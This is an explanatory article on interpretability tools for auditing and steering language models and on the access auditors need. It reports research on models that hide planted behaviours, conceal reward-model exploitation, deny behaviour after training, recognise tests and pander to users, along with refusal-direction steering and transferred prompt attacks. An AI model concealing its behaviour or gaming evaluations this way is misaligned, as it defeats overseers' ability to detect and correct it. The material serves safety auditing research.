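# Evaluating feature-level interpretability tools for auditing and steering neural networks

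## How tools read and edit the features inside a network

Feature-level interpretability tools aim to show which concepts a neural network is using, and often to change the network's behaviour by editing those concepts. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations. A method is white-box if it needs access to a model's internals, and black-box if it needs only inputs and outputs.

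White-box tools interest people who oversee AI systems because a model can pass a behavioural test for reasons that its answers do not reveal. For instance, it may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and never mention it. It is less clear whether the tools work. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list monitoring, steering and the removal of unwanted knowledge among the uses, but warn that the tools' explanations are often incomplete and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

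### Layers, activations and neurons

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, a module called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is there, and both add their results to the list instead of replacing it:

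new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed unembedding matrix to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

The simplest way to read an activation, one number at a time, often fails. Each number is the output of one unit, or neuron, and a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. If a neuron stood only for "blue", its output would be high on that word and near zero elsewhere, and a researcher could raise it by hand to push the network's output towards blue things. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents far more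 concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons as a direction, meaning a fixed proportion between their outputs, with some overlap between directions.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers assume represents one concept. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. Some concepts also look more like curved surfaces than straight directions. Most tools still treat features as directions, because this lets them measure and edit features with simple arithmetic.

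### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large list. Nobody supplies the list; training produces it. The builder runs the model over a great deal of text, stores the activations h from one place in one layer, and trains two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

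z = ReLU(Wh + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The list z has one entry per feature and is longer than h, commonly by a factor of 2 to 16. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make this loss small, on average, over the stored activations:

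loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the builder sets, and so pushes most entries of z to zero. Builders would rather penalize the number of active features, but a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so they use the sum instead. They also fix the length of every column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns, while just as many features stayed active.

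A network whose activations have only two numbers is enough to see this work. Suppose the SAE has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is active on French text, and the direction (0.6, −0.8), which is active on legal language. A French contract produces the activation (2.6, 0.7). The two directions have length 1 and stand at right angles, so multiplying entry by entry and adding gives each strength:

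French: 2.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 2.5

legal: 2.6 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.0

The decoder adds 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) to 1 × (0.6, −0.8) and gets back (2.6, 0.7) exactly. A researcher could not have read these strengths from either neuron alone, because the first neuron's 2.6, for example, combines 2.0 from French with 0.6 from legal language. To edit the activation, the researcher sets the French strength to zero and decodes again, which leaves (0.6, −0.8) as the input to the later layers. The researcher then has to run the model to find out whether it writes an English contract.

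The sparsity penalty also pushes feature strengths below their correct values, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the loss in this example is lowest at strengths of 2.4 and 0.9 instead of the correct 2.5 and 1.0, because the penalty falls from 0.70 to 0.66 while the reconstruction error rises only from 0 to 0.02. Several newer designs exist largely to avoid shrinkage. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any strength below it to zero. Benchmarks such as SAEBench compare these designs, and the results vary by metric.

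### Descriptions, probes and steering

An SAE outputs the strength of each feature but not its name. To name a feature, the builder searches a large body of text for the passages on which the feature is most active, then asks a language model what they have in common. The short label it returns is called the automatic description, and builders use this method to label lists that can run to millions of features. For the French feature, the labelling model would receive a page of French passages and return "French text". Because it receives only the passages with the strongest activity, it would give the same label to a feature that was strongly active on French and weakly active on anything with accented letters.

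A probe starts from the concept and looks for the direction. The tester collects labelled examples, say a thousand French texts and a thousand others, records the model's activation on each at a chosen layer, and trains a simple classifier on the results:

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and g converts the score into a probability. The tester then measures accuracy on examples not used in training. In the toy network, w should come out roughly proportional to (0.8, 0.6). If most of the French examples happen to be contracts, w may tilt towards legal language instead, and testing on more examples from the same collection will not reveal the error. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the information, even when high accuracy shows that it is present in the activations. A probe also needs labels, so it can only test for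 properties that somebody has thought of.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or by raising or suppressing a feature, as in the French contract. The commonest recipe for a direction needs no SAE. The researcher writes two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

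h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If activations average (2.6, 0.7) for French contracts and (0.6, −0.8) for English ones, then v is the difference, (2.0, 1.5). Adding v to the English average at α = 1 gives the French average, and adding it to the French average at α = −1 gives the English one. At α = 4, the English average becomes (8.6, 5.2), which is far from both averages, and real models pushed that far can start to produce incoherent text.

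Refusal is the standard real case. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that a model refuses with matched prompts that it answers, and searched over layers and token positions for the direction that worked best. Barez and colleagues judge that steering reliably shifts refusal, helpfulness and style, but that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another. A successful edit is much stronger evidence that the direction influences the behaviour than that it represents only the concept on its label, because one edit can change several features at once.

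### Tools that put activations into words

Three newer methods translate an activation into words more directly, and researchers now test them alongside SAEs.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive in sentiment. After the second layer, they scale the activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder and add it: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. They train the oracle on about a million examples, which include questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or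 after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The trained oracle can attempt questions unlike any in its training, such as what secret word a model has learned to hint at but never state. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe oracles that invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. Some also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and reasoning from it, which anyone with the text could do without access to the model's internals. Better training questions and activations from five neighbouring layers made answers less vague and reduced invented details, though their oracles still hallucinate frequently. On the secret-word task, they sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This raised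 precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four items in five.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being asked questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train one model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The loss is again the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², but text replaces the SAE's list of strengths. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Training on summaries written by another Claude model brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Researchers can also use an NLA to edit activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line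 of verse ending in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested a coming rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference, which worked roughly half the time. The loss does not reward truth, and the descriptions contain many false details, such as a king whom the passage never names. Broad themes, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, are right more often. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so running an NLA over every token of a long transcript is impractical.

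The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small nudge to an activation changes the model's last layer, at the same token and at all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. They average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer. For an activation h, they then compute softmax(U · norm(Jh)), where U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the result and softmax turns scores into probabilities, and rank words by probability. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list across a range of layers. The same directions can be used for edits: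 when they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. Averaging removes accidents of a single prompt, but *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar across contexts. A concept whose effect depends heavily on context could therefore be active but missing from the list. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

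### Makers, planted behaviours and demonstrations

AI laboratories build many of these tools to work on their own models. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to find out why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker kept appearing in the descriptions, which led Anthropic to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. Google's Gemma Scope provides ready-made SAEs for Google's open Gemma models, Llama Scope does the same for a Llama model, and the Neuronpedia platform lets outsiders browse such features. Much of the work on activation oracles comes from university researchers and from MATS, a research training programme. Companies such as Goodfire sell interpretability tools to customers who want to inspect,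 debug or steer models.

To test a tool against a known answer, researchers usually have to train a model to have a behaviour that the tool should detect. Such a model is called a model organism. One version of Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, learned to exploit 47 supposed biases in the system that scored its training answers, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know what the behaviour is try to find it. A tool's uplift is the difference in performance between investigators who have the tool and those who don't, all else equal. An investigator agent is a language model that conducts an audit by itself with a given set of tools. Agents make it practical to repeat an audit many times with a tool added or removed, including across collections of model organisms such as AuditBench.

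A maker's own demonstration is weaker evidence than a game of this kind, because the maker chooses the prompts, the layer, the steering strength and the excerpts on display. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that results can depend heavily on such choices. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, which restored odd numbers more effectively than steering in a random direction. Their appendix discloses two limits that the main result doesn't reveal. The model's behaviour here depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate through the public API, which is the access most outsiders have.

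Nobody has the true list of features, so a demonstration also can't be checked against it. Suppose the toy SAE had learned a third direction, (1, 0). The activation (2.6, 0.7) would then have a second exact description, as the sum of about 1.17 times the French direction and 1.67 times the new one. This description also uses two features, but their strengths add up to 2.83 instead of 3.5, so the training loss is lower. Deleting the French feature would now leave (1.67, 0) instead of (0.6, −0.8), although the network and the feature's direction have not changed.

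Full-sized SAEs have a version of this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random starting point often preserves fewer than half of its features, and the rare and context-specific ones vary most. A larger SAE may also split one feature of a smaller SAE into several. They advise treating an SAE's list of features as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may be just as good. Methods that answer in words have no reference list either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they generally lack ground truth for what an activation encodes, and they score their NLAs on special cases where they can anticipate part of the answer.

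## Turning a tool's claim into a testable statement

Without a true list of features to check against, a tester can only ask whether a claim about a tool makes predictions that come true. Many claims are too vague for that. Take "this feature detects deception", a typical claim about one SAE feature. It could mean any of the following:

- The model's activations contain information about whether it is deceiving somebody.
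- The feature's description fits the texts on which the feature is active.
- The model uses the feature when it deceives.
- An investigator who has the feature finds more deception than one who doesn't.
- The feature is reliable enough to base a decision on, such as blocking a response.

These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the next one down is false.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to make a vague claim testable. They start with the hypothesis that neurons selective for some feature are the "foundation" of a network's function, a claim too vague for any result to refute. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak. Their strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes the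 rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing those directions should impair the network more.

Published claims often fall short of this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association (A occurs with B) through intervention (changing A changes B) to counterfactuals (B would have been different for this very input without A). They place "represents the concept of deception" on the top rung, but the usual evidence for such wording is that a feature is active on certain texts, which shows only association. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share is rough because language models classified the claims, and rerunning the main model with a fixed prompt gave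 41.9% instead of 53.5%. It also reflects only how the claims were worded, so the findings behind them may be sound.

### What counts as deception

All five claims depend on what "deception" means. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. They argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably executing a learned reflex, not trying to make Alice believe something. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers could be honest.

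Better metrics won't fix bad labels. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the prompt to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes, but this takes careful work for each example. It is easier to narrow the claim, for instance to "this feature is active when the model follows an instruction to answer a factual question wrongly". That claim is testable, but it covers much less than most people would understand by "detects deception".

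### Presence, description and use

The usual evidence that information is present is a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why even a perfect AUROC of 1 leaves open what the probe measures. Let T be 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones, let N be 1 for texts about money and 0 for others, and compare two scores:

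s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, honest texts score 0 or 0.5 and deceptive texts score 1 or 1.5. Both scores rank every deceptive text above every honest one, but only s₂ changes with the topic.

Real probes can also respond to a concept that is correlated with their target. Klein trained probes to detect opinions of the service in restaurant reviews, using data in which food and service opinions agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in the opinion of the food. On one model, this edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. With uncorrelated training data, the range for near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. For a deception probe, the tester should therefore name the likely confusions, such as topic or tone, and make edits that change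 only those.

A tool's description of a neuron can be wrong even when the network contains the information described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons and rated highly. The neurons were active on 64% of the test strings that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions. These errors didn't lower the ratings because each rating was based on only ten passages, five of them chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. For example, the description "the years 2000 and 2001" could score perfectly for a neuron that responds only to "2000" if "2001" didn't appear in the sample.

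A feature described as representing deception may activate on stories about liars but not when the model itself lies. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues had 38 models play a game in which lying about a hidden role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. When they examined features of a Gemma model, those described as "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies. In a separate insider-trading test, unlabelled features of Llama models separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the features that separated them best included those for trade execution code and quantity fields, which may reflect trading more than deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only twice.

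To find out whether a model uses some information, a tester has to change or remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to probes, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets it out as four checks. Does the model contain the information? Does it perform worse without it? Is the loss greater than after removing the same amount of random information? Does adding the information back restore performance? For a probe with direction w, the simplest removal is:

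h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy network, this is the same edit as setting the French strength to zero.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a test of this kind on a truth probe. They told a Gemma model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The model's answers remained valid throughout. Most flips went from "True" to "False" (86 against 4 in one set of 800 statements), so the edit controlled the answer without making the model more honest.

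An accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the feature is useful for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on two Gemma models for how well they track the input and how strongly they push the output towards matching words. Few features scored high on both. Raising one feature, active on the word "primary", had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model just repeated "school".

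A tool doesn't have to satisfy the five claims in order, though. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, middle-layer activations influenced the answer although probes could barely read the count from them, while in the final layers the reverse was true. A low probe score therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the information. A detector can also work even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe with an AUROC above 99% at spotting when a model's planted bad behaviour has been triggered, and a safety filter may need nothing more.

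### Help and decisions

A tool's usefulness depends partly on the investigator using it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that tools that surface relevant evidence do not always improve investigator agents' performance. In two thirds of the runs that offered one text-completion tool, agents never called it, and noisy tools drew them away from strategies that would have worked. Measuring uplift directly accounts for this, but the result is specific to the investigators and behaviours tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

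A tool can also be helpful without being fit for decisions. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest responses, which would help somebody choose which transcripts to read. To catch more than 99% of lies, however, it had to flag over 10% of honest responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 responses, the classifier would then flag 99 of the 100 lies and about 9,990 honest responses, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct. That would be too inaccurate for automatic blocking, but it might be acceptable as a first filter before a more careful check.

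### Five dimensions and four formulas

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every interpretability method on five dimensions, because different methods currently report metrics that nobody can compare.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the tool's importance scores match the effects of editing the parts it scores? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
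| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Loss recovery |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Effects of removing or isolating them |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | Accuracy in predicting the model, with and without it |

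Causal validity is relevant to whether the model uses a feature, and human interpretability is relevant to whether the tool helps. None of the metrics for these two properties is an error rate at a decision threshold, so a tester who wants to support a decision has to add one.

Let M be the average score for a behaviour, such as the share of prompts on which the model deceives, and let S be the feature or set of features under test. To "replace" S means to overwrite its activity with reference values, such as zero or an average. The causal formulas are then:

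necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(normal)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(normal)

specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects| on the target and all control behaviours

where effect = M(normal) − M(S replaced). Loss recovery applies to methods that rebuild activations, such as SAEs. It uses the model's prediction loss L with its original activations, with the rebuilt ones, and with the activations ablated, meaning removed or replaced by noise:

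loss recovery = (L(rebuilt) − L(ablated)) / (L(original) − L(ablated))

A value of 1 means the model performs as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals, and a value of 0 means it performs no better than it does with the activations ablated.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a model deceives on 40% of test prompts. Ablating a feature labelled "deception" cuts this to 30%, so the feature's necessity is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. Ablating a random feature of equal size cuts it to 38%, a necessity of 0.05. When everything except the labelled feature is replaced, the model deceives on 4% of prompts, so the feature's sufficiency is 4/40 = 0.1. The loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the SAE's reconstructed activations and 6.0 with the activations ablated, so loss recovery is (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9. This high score is an average over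 all text, and the unrecovered tenth could include what matters for deception.

The labelled feature has five times the effect of the random one. Whether this difference is meaningful depends partly on the number of prompts. If the tester ran 100 separate prompts in each condition, the standard error of the 10-point drop would be about 7 points, and chance could easily explain the drop. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 2 points. One random feature is also too few for a comparison, since another might have cut the rate to 33%.

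Suppose ablating the labelled feature changes deception by 10 points and two control behaviours, refusal and politeness, by 8 and 2. Its specificity is then 10 / (10 + 8 + 2) = 0.5. A feature that affected all three equally would score 0.33, so 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds. The score is also easy to manipulate through the choice of controls. Leaving out refusal raises it to 10/12, or 0.83, while keeping refusal and adding ten more controls that each change by one point lowers it to 0.33.

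Barez and colleagues concede much of this. They say their metrics are not uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating on data, and that results can depend on the task. Loss recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Low necessity is also ambiguous, because a second pathway in the model may take over when the tester removes the first. A tester therefore can't use their framework to decide whether a necessity of 0.25 is a pass. Running all five dimensions may also take too many resources for large studies.

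### What to fix before the test

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) offers a useful standard for designing a test, which is how likely the method would be to reveal that the supposed mechanism was absent. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, did badly by this standard. Leavitt and Morcos recount that many of them looked nearly the same after researchers reset all of the network's parameters. A tester can guard against such failures by settling six things before seeing any results.

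- The success criterion. This should include the threshold, the control behaviours, the likely confusions, and a check that the edited model still produces coherent output.
- Held-out data. The prompts used to choose a feature, layer or threshold should not be the ones that decide the result. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their data and tested them on the other half, where removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing as many probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The ordering held, but the gap was much smaller than the headline figures of 27% and 6% suggest.
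- Baselines. Random features of matched size are the minimum, particularly as Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. Single neurons and supervised probes show whether something simpler does as well. For a probe, the tester can shuffle the labels, retrain and subtract the resulting accuracy from the real one. When measuring uplift, investigators without the tool should get as many queries to the model, since extra questioning alone can draw out a behaviour.
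- Random seeds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that without robustness, one behaviour can have several interpretations that lead to different results. Since a retrained SAE has a partly different list of features, the tester also has to decide what counts as finding the same feature again, for instance a minimum similarity between directions.
- Strengths to try. In one example from Arad and colleagues, raising a "hair" feature did nothing at low strength, produced a sensible sentence about hair at medium strength, and made the model repeat "hair" at high strength. Somebody who tries twenty strengths and reports the best one is likely to overstate the effect, unless they choose it on separate data.
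- Who chooses the examples. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers can cherry-pick without intending to. It is safer for somebody other than the maker to draw the examples at random once the tool is final, and to report the failures along with the successes.

A testable claim that the invented feature is useful might set three conditions for ablating it on 1,000 held-out prompts. Ablation must lower the rate of deception by more than it does for at least 95 of 100 random features of equal size, change neither control behaviour by more than 3 points, and leave at least 99% of responses coherent. The feature would fail this test whatever the results for the random features, because ablating it changed refusal, a control behaviour, by 8 points.

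## Obtaining the access each test needs

Testing that claim would require 102,000 responses for the deception rate alone: 1,000 from the unedited model, 1,000 with the labelled feature ablated, and 1,000 for each of the 100 random features. The tester would also need permission to change the model's activations while it generates text. Commercial AI services usually don't let customers do this, so the developer of a closed model decides which tests outsiders can run.

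| Access | Tests it permits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measuring how often a behaviour occurs; searching by trial and error for prompts that cause failures |
| Prefilled text and sampling controls | Making the model continue a response that the tester has begun; comparing the probabilities of different answers |
| Activations | If the tester can read them: probes, SAE features and their descriptions. If the tester can also edit them: ablation and steering, with random features as controls |
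| Gradients | Efficient searches for inputs that cause failures; ranking features by their influence on an answer; fitting a Jacobian lens |
| Weights and the right to fine-tune | Retraining the model to bring out suppressed abilities; building activation oracles, NLAs and model organisms |
| Earlier checkpoints | Finding the training stage at which a behaviour or feature appeared; before-and-after tests of a fix |
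| Training data | Tracing a behaviour to the examples that caused it; checking for overlap between training and test material |
| The tool's own weights and training data | Rerunning the tool on fresh examples; retraining it from other random seeds; checking whether its builder trained it on the test cases |

The rows do not all build on one another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats documents, code and training data as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor could have without any access to the model. The paper calls limited access to internals, such as output probabilities alone, "grey-box" access.

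### What each kind of access adds

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's response and letting it continue. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that prefilling helps draw confessions from a model with a hidden objective. Access to output probabilities helps testers detect small effects. To tell a 1% chance of some one-word answer from a 2% chance by sampling, a tester needs more than 2,000 responses in each condition, but a tester with access to the probability can get it in a single reading.

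Access to activations makes a different kind of audit possible. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested whether language models' decisions depend on attributes such as gender in four simulated tasks: judicial trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. For credit scoring, they take an applicant's profile, remove or neutralise any explicit mention of gender, and edit the activation h along a gender direction v:

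h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, ρ measures how far the activation lies from a neutral point along that direction, and λ, between −1 and 1, is the steering strength. If the credit rating changes with λ, the model is sensitive to gender. The method often found substantial dependence where changing gender words in the text had suggested little or none. This could have been a false alarm, because an edited activation is an artificial input, but a second way of varying the text also exposed bias that changing gender words had missed. That supports the white-box result, but it also means a better black-box test could have found the problem.

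A gradient measures how a tiny change in each number of an activation would affect some output, such as the probability of a refusal. A tester who can edit activations but not compute gradients can estimate the same thing by slightly changing one number at a time, but for an activation of 5,000 numbers this takes 5,000 extra runs instead of one gradient calculation. Outsiders sometimes use gradients from another model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising a prompt against an open model and then trying it on the closed models.

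A tester who has the weights, or at least the right to fine-tune, can check whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it, since fine-tuning on a few new examples can undo much of that training. The newer tools whose output is in words also depend on the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialize both halves of an NLA from the model being studied. The describing half is a full copy, and the rebuilding half keeps only the layers up to the one being read. Nobody can build an NLA of that design for a closed model without the developer's help.

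Earlier checkpoints matter most when training may have taught a model to hide something. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same planted behaviour as the Claude Haiku 3.5 model organism, then trained it further to deny that behaviour. An automated interrogator drew out confessions before the denial training but almost none after it. An auditor with only the final checkpoint would see a confession rate near zero and couldn't tell whether the model was hiding the behaviour or didn't have it.

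Access to a model's training data can help testers confirm or refute an explanation suggested by an interpretability tool. Anthropic, for example, used training data to trace its model's unexpected use of Russian to faulty examples. The tool's own training data is also relevant, though easier to overlook. A detector that performs well on a planted behaviour may have learned from the documents used to plant it, and the tester can't rule this out from the detector's scores.

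### Whether black-box access is enough

In January 2024, when outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of queries, Casper and colleagues argued that no finite number of queries can guarantee the absence of a failure without further assumptions. A tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random and sees no failure can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 for prompts of that kind. Black-box access also keeps the tester from examining a system's parts separately, so the tester may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

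Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user, as an example of what access to internals could add. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering. They argue that if a classifier could not tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. This places too much trust in classifiers, because a simple probe may miss information that the model nevertheless uses, as happened with the image models that count objects. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect, and much of their case rests on gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and access to documents. Most of that case would therefore hold even if SAEs added little to an audit, and the success of white-box attacks is not evidence for SAEs.

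A working auditor of algorithms, writing as mathbabe (2024) in *Black box auditing is fine*, was unimpressed by Casper and colleagues' list of limitations and put it down to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access in more detail. It presents such access as the necessary minimum because queries produce evidence about the specific system under audit, work whatever the system's design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is doubtful for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. But the paper leaves open when an audit needs more than queries, and Casper and colleagues recommend deeper access where people want more scrutiny, so the two papers are closer than their titles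 suggest.

Security is the more serious objection. Leaked weights could help competitors and let anybody misuse the model. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't fully solve this, because an outsider might be able to reconstruct them from some combinations of weights and activations. Sharing a small subset of the weights might be harmless, though. Casper and colleagues point out that financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, and that employees may be the bigger risk, since rival AI companies keep recruiting them. The comparison with financial auditors has a weakness, which Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge, because US regulators enforce those auditors' rules. Without a similar legal structure, it is unclear whether a laboratory could hold visiting auditors to its rules as firmly as it holds its staff.

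Another drawback of deep access is the time it takes to use. Configuring a fine-tuning run can take weeks or months of testing, though an auditor who had the developer's existing code would avoid most of that work.

### Arrangements short of handing over the model

Under remote execution, the auditor writes an experiment and the developer runs it on its own servers, so the weights never leave them. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any white-box procedure. In one variant, the auditor develops the experiment on a mock model with mock data, then submits it to run on the real model and data. Either way, the developer can learn what the auditor suspects before there is a result. The developer can also refuse a request on security grounds, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes. The auditor also has to trust that the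 job ran on the model that customers use. The auditor can partly check this by comparing output probabilities from the job with those from the public service on the same prompts, if the service provides them.

On-site work is more flexible. Casper and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities. AI companies have recently begun to try something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer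 data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the architecture could make white-box tests harder, since a tester has to know something about a model's layers to choose one for a probe.

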